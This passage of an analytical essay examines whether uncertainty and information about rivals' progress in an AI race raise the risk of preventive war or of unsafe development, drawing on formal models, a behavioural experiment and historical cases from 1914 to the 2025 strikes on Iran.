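In the slower case, suspicion levels off at 44%. The model assumes that everyone would notice a finished weapon, for example because the builder tests it, so its continued absence is some evidence that the programme has not reached the second stage. In the faster case, this evidence is too weak to stop suspicion from rising. Once suspicion passes a threshold, the watcher attacks without any new information, and it may find afterwards that the programme had made little progress. If suspicion never reaches the threshold, the watcher keeps waiting and may be surprised by a finished weapon. News that the builder is still in the first stage resets suspicion to zero, so a crisis can build for years and then end without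 an attack or a concession.

The historical evidence fits the pattern but is thin. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that Bas and Coe examined 219 cases. States made preventive attacks in about 6% of the cases where a programme's estimated time to success was under four years, and in 1.9% where it was longer. They were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. Even 6% of all 219 cases would be only about 13 attacks, so a few events could change the comparison. States usually did not attack, even when they believed a rival was close.

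Coe finds that better monitoring reduces mistaken wars because it lets the watcher wait. But the watcher sometimes waits too long, and Bas and Coe warn that policies to improve monitoring may encourage proliferation.

The watcher in Bas and Coe's model may attack a programme it can see clearly, whereas in the game based on Debs and Monteiro a visible programme never starts. The models differ because, without an agreement, Bas and Coe's watcher attacks in response to the builder's progress, not its decision to invest, so the builder has no reason not to begin. Coe also considers agreements in which the watcher rewards the builder for not investing and punishes it for cheating. These depend heavily on the watcher's ability to detect cheating.

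Bas and Coe conclude that states are most likely to make nonproliferation deals when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. If the same holds for AI, a government that expected a large reward for stopping just short of superintelligence would have a reason to race to that point.

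### Can anyone call off the shift?

Debs and Monteiro's argument is compatible with the argument from commitment. In Fearon's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever anyone does, so no threat can stop it. Debs and Monteiro consider power shifts that come from an investment, which the rising state can cancel, so a threat can keep the peace.

Commitment still matters when the investment is hidden. In Coe's account, war happens because the builder cannot make a binding promise not to build the weapon, or not to exploit it once built. If it could make either promise, the watcher's ignorance would be harmless. Uncertainty makes the commitment problem dangerous in cases where openness would have contained it.

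Companies would keep training more capable models for their customers even if no government wanted strategic dominance, and this commercial incentive makes the threat of attack less effective. Suppose the builder's programme also earns 300 in profits if nobody attacks it. The chance of detection needed to discourage the programme then rises from 43% to 81%, because the builder has far more to gain. If an attack destroyed only some of the profits, the builder would be even harder to discourage.

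Commercial development also makes monitoring harder, because a large AI programme may have no strategic purpose. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, doubts that visible signs alone will reveal whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors, add that civilian and military AI systems are often functionally identical, so inspecting them would mean looking into a state's military and economic secrets.

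The effect of a threat probably depends on how much it demands. A government told to stop its country's AI development would have strong reasons to resist, because this would be much like being told to stop its economic growth. If the threat ruled out only one particular step, such as letting AI systems run the research on their successors without limits, the country would keep most of the commercial profits. The threat could then work as it does in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case, but only if the watcher could tell when the builder was taking that step. The builder's government would also need enough control over its companies to make them comply.

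Bas and Coe's model fits a leader in AI watching a follower better than a follower watching a leader, because the watcher in the model already has the weapon and wants to keep the builder from getting it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges preventive war to be unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A leader that did not know how far its rival lagged would grow increasingly suspicious, like the watcher in the model.

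Uncertainty about a rival's intentions can give a government a reason to wait, even while uncertainty about the rival's progress gives it a reason to strike. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. The declining state can protect itself through limited containment short of war. This reduces the rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, so its cooperation reveals more about its goals. In this model, the declining state starts a preventive war only when it knows that the two states' goals are incompatible.

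### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the Perry World House collection that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states expect transformative AI but do not know what their rivals can do or intend to do with it. She bases this on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. If states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst, and some may decide to strike before a rival grows stronger. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

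Like Rendall and colleagues, Kreps considers AI harder to count than missiles, because the important progress is in data, private code and computing clusters. Companies add to the uncertainty because their timetables and incentives can differ from those of their governments. If ambiguity is the main danger, she reasons, a faster, more visible path to AGI could be safer than a long, secretive one.

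Kreps also thinks that AGI could help stabilise crises. It might, for instance, simulate the economic effects of sanctions or estimate how a rival would interpret a military move. She proposes that governments and companies build their own simulation systems but use common protocols for testing them and reporting their results. Rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other, even if they still wanted different things.

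Her argument assumes moderate transparency, in which leading governments and companies can observe such things as test results and the scale of each other's training, while the details of their models remain secret. It also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties may arrive sooner. Over such a long period, even a small yearly risk of miscalculation could add up to a large one.

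Brundage's chapter doesn't mention hers, but the collection's editors contrast the two. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people can. On that timetable, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten.

Brundage sees speed itself as a cause of danger. Developers gain by being first, and AI is difficult to make safe, so they cut corners. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but external testing now typically takes days or weeks. He accepts that more mature safety procedures explain some of this change, but he attributes part of it to competition.

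He expects fast competition to make several kinds of crisis more likely. Automated military systems might start a "flash war", escalating before people understood what was happening. A state or a terrorist group might use AI for a biological attack or a cyberattack, or humans might lose control of an advanced system. He also foresees preventive war (he calls it "preemptive") to stop a rival from gaining an intolerable AI capability. The Cold War rivals had years to work out doctrines and set up communication channels, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might strike "even with incomplete information".

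So in Brundage's account, too, uncertainty could lead to war. He and Kreps disagree about whether racing faster would shorten the uncertain period enough to offset the added danger. Suppose the period lasts 20 years, with a 1% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 18%. If the race took only 5 years but the yearly risk rose to 4%, the total would be almost the same. Racing faster reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk grows by a smaller factor than the time shrinks.

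Bas and Coe's model gives some reason to expect the danger in each year to grow. With λ at 0.2, doubling the speed of the first stage raises the watcher's suspicion from 26% to 50% after five periods without news. Coe finds that a watcher who expects quick progress is willing to attack when less sure that an attack is needed. This supports Brundage on speed, although it doesn't bear on the stabilising uses of AGI that Kreps has in mind.

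Kreps's argument about visibility is stronger, since a builder has less to gain from an investment it cannot hide. But moderate transparency may not reveal what matters. According to Brundage, outsiders could know exactly where the hardware is and still not know who controls it or how good the algorithms are. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, but these reveal more about a programme's size than about how close it is to success.

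Rivals might not agree even to that much openness. Kreps acknowledges a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if another hides its own. She names China as a state that might prefer secrecy. The collection's editors observe that much depends on whether competition makes transparency less likely. A race fast enough to satisfy Kreps could discourage the openness her argument requires.

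Fearon, writing in the same collection, does not expect any AGI to predict whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, or whether such a war would become nuclear, because the information needed is too vast and small events matter too much. Kreps's argument requires only that rivals could benefit from shared rough probabilities. In a race for a decisive advantage, though, even accurate forecasts could leave the losing state with a reason to attack. They might correct its mistaken hopes of winning a war, or its false suspicions about a secret programme, but the state would also learn earlier that it was going to lose the race.

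## Does knowing who is ahead make developers take more risks or fewer?

A race can end in disaster even if no rival attacks. A developer in a hurry may skip a test or release a system it does not yet understand, and the resulting accident may harm its rivals too. Knowing who is ahead affects this risk differently from the risk of war.

Precautions use time and money that a developer could spend on finishing first. Brundage's account of companies cutting corners relies on this trade-off between safety and speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of it.

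### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has three characteristics:

- Capability (c) is its skill and resources. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and µ, and every value is equally likely.
- Safety (s) is the level of precaution it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity (e) is how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1.

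A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. With two teams, i and j, the expected payoff of team i is

sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − e) × sⱼ × P(j wins)

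At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, that is enough for the weakest team to beat a fully careful leader, but if µ is 10, most gaps in capability are too wide to close this way.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

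s = µ/(en)

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

Weak teams then take the most risk, because they will probably lose otherwise. If everyone knows every team's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The best team wins, with a safety level of

s = Δ/e

In all three cases, a result above 1 means complete safety. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

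| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". A team that doesn't know where it ranks has little reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones have a reason to take risks. Once they also know each other's, a leader with a close rival has a reason too.

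Revealing rivals' capabilities to teams that already know their own can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the other parameters. With private information, a disaster can happen only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak, whereas with public information it can happen whenever the two best teams are close. As capability becomes more important (higher µ), the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close race. When µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk is about 1% with private information and 10% with public.

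Extra teams also increase the danger in most cases. The exception is a race with private information where capability matters a great deal, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines a related trade-off, in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to end in catastrophe. In markets above a critical size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

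The practical choice is usually between private and public information, because total ignorance is not a realistic policy. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were close to total ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that regularly test their models against one another's know more than that.

### Luck and decisive races

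Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption for a race between two states, because research also involves luck. They write k for a state's performance, which is its capability minus its safety, and give state i a chance of winning of

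P(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)]

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance wins it. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. Decisiveness in this sense is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns how much the winner gains. The winner of a race that depended mostly on luck could still gain lasting dominance.

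In this model, disclosure can lead states to take more risks or fewer, depending on how far apart they are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees that cutting safety would probably not be enough to catch up, and the leader can be careful and probably still win. But states that learn they are close cut safety sharply, because a small gain in performance could decide the race.

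The balance between these effects depends on decisiveness, m. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. As m approaches zero, both states take full precautions whatever they know, because cutting corners gains them almost nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that ignorance of all capabilities is always at least as safe as private information.

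At these values of µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% with either private or public information if the better performer always wins. Adding moderate luck makes public information safer, because luck weakens the incentive to cut corners, and does so most when the race is close.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain about what a bomb would require. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness. They note that the United States later conducted its first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. However, the team had by then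 shown that such a disaster was improbable, which weakens the example.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' other cases concern what rivals knew. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed that it was far behind and built missiles quickly, but found in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the space race was close, and the United States sped up its own programme and put a satellite in orbit in January 1958. These cases are better evidence about racing than about accidents, because a country can build more missiles without neglecting safety. The missile case can also be interpreted in more than one way. In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues described the Soviet Union as ahead and therefore in less of a hurry, while in the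 published version they described its bluff as having backfired.

If the model is right, openness is most useful early, when nobody knows which line of research will work, and most dangerous near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which verification slows the race during development but causes instability in the final "breakout" stage. This complicates Kreps's proposal of moderate transparency, because rivals that had opened their programmes to each other in the early years would find it hard to go back to not knowing each other's progress just before the end.

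Exaggerated claims of rapid and certain AI progress can also be dangerous. States act on how decisive they believe an AI advantage would be, so these claims may lead them to give up safety for an advantage that does not exist.

### A wide gap and a narrow one

When two states know each other's capability, and in the limiting case where the better performer always wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues find, as Armstrong and colleagues did, that the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity. In this example, enmity is 0.8.

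If the gap is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety level below 0.15, so winning would be worth less than 0.15 to it. Losing is worth 0.15 (0.2 × 0.75), so it has no reason to try. The leader cannot be much more careful without giving the laggard a reason to cut its safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.18 it would get by losing.

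If the gap is only 0.1, by the same reasoning the leader must cut its safety to 0.125, and the risk rises to 87.5%. Losing is then worth 0.025 to the laggard, compared with 0.15 when it was far behind. A laggard that almost catches up makes its own position worse, because the leader gives up most of its precautions to stay ahead.

Luck makes the narrow race much less dangerous. The table, calculated from the payoffs and winning formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, compares this limit with a race in which m is 5.

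| Gap in capability | Risk if the better performer always wins | Risk if m is 5 | Leader's chance of winning if m is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 49% | 55% |

In the close race, cutting corners now only somewhat improves the chance of winning, so the leader keeps its safety level at 0.54. With the wide gap, the leader is more careful than before, at 0.84, but the laggard wins about one race in four with a safety level of only 0.44. These two changes almost cancel out. The wide gap is still safer, but by 22 percentage points instead of 62.

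These figures count only the winner's precautions. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states become less careful, because each takes the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.8, and the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, the model gives a safety level 40% lower than with the winner's precautions alone, unless the states would have been careful enough to reach the maximum anyway.

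### The frustrated laggard

A wide gap between competitors isn't always safer than a narrow one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. Each state knows how far the other has progressed. Greater knowledge lets a state build a more powerful version or deploy an older version more safely, and at the highest level of knowledge the danger disappears.

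In one illustration, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, but a 1% chance if it deploys a version one level below that. The laggard's best version is one level behind the leader's, and deploying it carries the 11% risk. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy that same version at a 1% risk.

The laggard takes the gamble only if it minds losing a great deal and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning. Let a be the probability that deploying the inferior version ends the race, and let δ₁ be the smaller of the two risks, 1% in the illustration. For suitable values of the other parameters, Stafford and colleagues find that the outcome depends on e × a:

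- Up to 2δ₁, both states wait until the technology is safe.
- Between 2δ₁ and a higher threshold, the laggard holds back, and a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- Above that threshold, the laggard gambles, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

They compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level may not risk cheating, and those far behind give up, but one slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only chance of winning. The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

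The draft also finds that safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17%. If the risk is slightly higher, the laggard can hold back. Research that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below it can therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Further improvements reduce the overall risk again. The draft does not conclude that safety research is harmful in general. At high enmity, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, in which case making them safer helps.

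The models reach different conclusions about close races mainly because they treat learning differently. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each team chooses its precautions once, and a team that catches up makes the race closer without making the technology safer. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, knowledge makes a system of a given power safer, and a state can wait to learn more. A laggard that catches up therefore gains an alternative to gambling. The laggard in this model can also cause a disaster when the leader has held back or failed to deploy successfully, whereas in the basic version of the other models only the winner can.

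For AI, much depends on whether the leading developers are learning to control systems as well as build them. If they are, a laggard with a less advanced but still powerful system could be the most dangerous actor. If control lags behind capability for everyone, the leader is no safer than the laggard when each builds the most advanced system it can, and a close race is more worrying.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. When they are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe bad enough. When one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. Certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a pause more attractive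 because racing might not succeed.

### What people did in an experiment

All these results assume rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and earned it more immediately. Unsafe choices also increased the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner received a prize of 100 units.

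The experiment did not confirm the researchers' hypotheses. Players made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis showed that players responded to their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had also played safe.

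The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The same estimates suggest that the pattern disappeared, or reversed slightly, for a player who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish causes.

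Both players could always see the score and each other's choices, so the experiment does not show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the danger in the models affects everyone. Still, the strongest finding was that one player's risk-taking encourages the other's, which suggests that governments may learn from disclosure whether their rival is cutting corners, as well as who is ahead.

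### Fewer accidents, more reason to attack

In most of these models, a leader who is far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing. But in the bargaining example, a rival with little chance of winning had the strongest reason to attack. A large lead may therefore raise the risk of war, even though it lowers the risk of an accident.

When m = 5, widening the gap lowers the risk of an accident from 49% to 27%, but it could also lead to war. With the narrow gap, the leader has a 55% chance of winning, which is low enough in the bargaining example for the rival to keep the peace even if war costs it only 10. With the wide gap, the leader's chance rises to 73%, and the rival would attack if war cost it 10 but not if it cost 200. If a war would be as bad as an accident and the narrow gap carried no risk of war, the wide gap would be safer overall as long as its risk of war was below about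 30%.

That calculation combines two models that were not designed to be used together, and interactions between them could change the answer. A leader that expected an attack would have less time than its lead implied, so it might give up precautions to finish before the attack came. The wide gap would then bring a risk of war without the usual reduction in accidents. A laggard that saw the leader giving up precautions would have another reason to attack, since a disaster would harm the laggard too.

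Recent formal work on AI races mostly leaves out the link between a lead and the risk of attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that rivals may attack to prevent a power shift, but set that danger aside to study accidents. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states can race or pause but cannot attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that competing players always deploy AGI too early from society's point of view, even if they consider the harm a global disaster would do to them. In that paper, though, pre-emption means deploying before a rival, not attacking its programme. Katzke and Futerman include both war and loss of control in the low payoff they give to a state that races alone, but that payoff does not change with the size of the lead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the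 leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact can prevent a race depends partly on the gap between them.

Lower enmity would reduce the risk of both accidents and attacks. In the race that the better performer always wins, cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 removes the accident risk when the gap is 0.6, and lowers it from 87.5% to 75% when the gap is 0.1. A state that minds losing less also has less to gain from an attack. But if the winner might threaten its survival, a rival has good reason to consider losing almost as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a laggard in that race takes no precautions.

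## What have states done when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon?

Several governments in the past century expected a rival to gain a weapon or an army that would shift the balance of power against them. None of those rivals was close to a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense, but leaders still had to choose between fighting early and living with a stronger opponent, as in the models of preventive war.

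### Germany in 1914

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when the state with the strongest military expects a deep and inevitable decline. On his account, Germany had the best army in Europe in 1914 but expected Russia to overtake it. Russia planned to complete a large expansion of its army by 1917. The German foreign secretary later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight while it could still win. Copeland concludes that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg deliberately steered the crisis of July 1914 towards war and waited for Russia to mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame.

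Many historians doubt that Germany's leaders wanted such a large war. Konrad Jarausch argued in 1969 that Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk, wanting a local war against Serbia, accepting the possibility of a continental one and hoping to avoid a world war. Fear of decline also cannot by itself explain why war came in 1914, because Moltke had already called for war "the sooner the better" in December 1912 and no war followed.

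German leaders were fairly sure that Russia would grow stronger, but much less sure what Britain would do, and Bethmann Hollweg hoped it would stay out. If Copeland is right, they went to war because they were confident that Germany would decline, and they underestimated how hard the war would be because they misjudged Britain. They may also have overestimated Russia, which Germany defeated by early 1918 while also fighting in the west, although Russia had gone to war before completing its army programme.

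### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build some eventually. The logic of preventive war implied attacking during those years. Gentile writes in an account of postwar military planning that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike first.

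The United States also lacked the means to win such a war quickly. It had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In terms of the bargaining example, war would have brought heavy losses and a low chance of decisive victory.

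US officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. Bas and Coe's model allows for this kind of surprise.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little control over the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from 1948 and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. For four years, Stalin knew that he was behind. He ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 but did not attack the United States. He had no practical way to destroy American bomb plants, and his army in Europe gave him a conventional deterrent.

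Talk of preventive war increased after the US nuclear monopoly ended. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) covers the years from 1949 to 1954, when the United States still had a large nuclear lead but expected to lose it. In spring 1950, NSC-68, a major policy paper, rejected preventive war, partly because its drafters doubted that atomic attacks alone would make Moscow surrender. That August, Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly favoured a war to bring about peace, and the administration disowned his speech. President Eisenhower raised the question again in a private memo in 1953, but his administration's formal policy also rejected preventive war.

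### China's bomb, 1963–1964

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how the United States considered attacking the nuclear programme of China, a much weaker rival, in the early 1960s. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable, though nobody in his government had yet fully analysed what a Chinese bomb would mean. According to a Defense Department report quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated*, officials would have to think of "a possible 100 million deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened.

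In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs listed ways to put pressure on China, including sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, wrote in his covering memo that overt force was unrealistic but would be more effective with Soviet approval. In July Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev declined to discuss it and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

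American officials then discussed a commando raid with Taiwan. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the plant at Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another failure like the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air strikes. It required so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

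Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was the most effective opponent of an attack on China's nuclear programme. He argued that China's bomb would not change "the real relations of power" for the foreseeable future, because American forces could still devastate China while China could not reach the United States. He also thought an attack would delay the programme by only four or five years, might miss undiscovered facilities, and would encourage China to rebuild underground.

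Henry Rowen of the Defense Department argued for an American attack at a planning lunch in September 1964. He pointed out how much Soviet power had grown in the 15 years since the first Soviet test, and thought that delaying the Chinese bomb by even two to five years could be valuable. According to a memo by the White House official Robert Komer, Rowen conceded that he had assumed the best case for an attack and the worst case for Chinese behaviour without one. Both men expected China to get the bomb, but they disagreed about how much it would shift the balance of power and how far ahead the government should look.

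By then Lyndon Johnson was president. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes a note that McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, wrote on a memo about a possible strike: "I'm for this." Burr and Richelson think it is unclear whether Bundy meant an attack or further study. On 15 September, Bundy and the other senior advisers agreed to let China's test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone, and Johnson approved. He faced an election in November and wanted to avoid a war with China. On 25 September, the Soviet ambassador turned down a last US approach.

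Better information about the date of the test would probably not have changed the decision. CIA director McCone noted in his *Memorandum for the Record* that Secretary of State Dean Rusk saw little use for such information, because Rusk considered the test inevitable and knew of no political action he would take in response.

Poor information could have undermined an attack on China's nuclear program. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook Baotou for a plutonium plant. They expected no test before 1965, but China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964. The uranium came from the Lanzhou plant, which Robert Johnson had said months earlier might be impossible to complete. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

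Burr and Richelson conclude that officials who expected a nuclear-armed China to be cautious were much closer to the truth than Kennedy or Bundy, and that an attack would have done far more harm than good. This is easier to see in hindsight, but Robert Johnson had made most of the argument before China's nuclear test.

### Attacks on Iraq and Iran

In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The reactor was officially civilian, and international inspectors monitored it. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Prime Minister Menachem Begin publicly expressed no doubt that if Israel had waited, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel "would have been lost".

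The attack was also unusually easy. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq had one main facility whose loss could delay the programme, and that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The raid's longer-term effect is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it led Iraq to begin a more determined secret programme. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, some nuclear facilities survived partly because American planners did not know they existed or where they were.

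In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, which had no active nuclear weapons programme. The previous October, American intelligence agencies had told the government with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its banned weapons programmes, although the State Department's intelligence bureau found the nuclear evidence unconvincing. International inspectors then returned to Iraq, and less than two weeks before the invasion they told the United Nations Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. An American-led team that searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

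In the game based on Debs and Monteiro, an innocent builder can prevent war by letting the watcher see more. Iraq gave inspectors access in the last months before the war, though without cooperating fully, but the United States still invaded because the Bush administration trusted its own suspicions more than the inspectors' findings. The administration also had other reasons to want Saddam Hussein gone, which makes the war a weaker test of the theory. But Record (2004), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, saw the invasion as part of a broader policy, describing the American "war on terrorism" as really a war to stop states from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

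The attack on Iran in June 2025 fell between these cases. Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade, so its programme was real, but American intelligence agencies had judged in the spring that it was not building a bomb. Israel's government said Iran could build one quickly and began attacking nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders on 13 June. On 22 June the United States bombed three sites, including an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. A ceasefire followed two days later.

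Years earlier, Fuhrmann had expected Iran's many sites to make a successful attack less likely, since an attacker would have to destroy several of them, but they did not prevent an attack. Afterwards, inspectors could not account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, and officials disagreed about whether the attack had set the programme back by months or years. The United States and Israel attacked again in late February 2026, with aims that went well beyond the nuclear programme. The first attack had not removed the problem, which is the difficulty Leventoğlu and Slantchev raised.

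### What the wider record shows

Fuhrmann, writing in about 2012, counted more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states had attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water for Germany. Most of the attacks happened during wars that were already under way. Several other governments seriously considered an attack outside such a war, and most of them held back:

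| Possible attacker | Target | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | China, which already had nuclear weapons | 1969 | No attack |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Asked for American help and did not get it |
| India | Pakistan's enrichment plant | 1982–87 | Once approved, then called off at the last minute |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Negotiated a temporary deal |
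| Israel | Syria's reactor | 2007 | Bombed it after the United States declined to |

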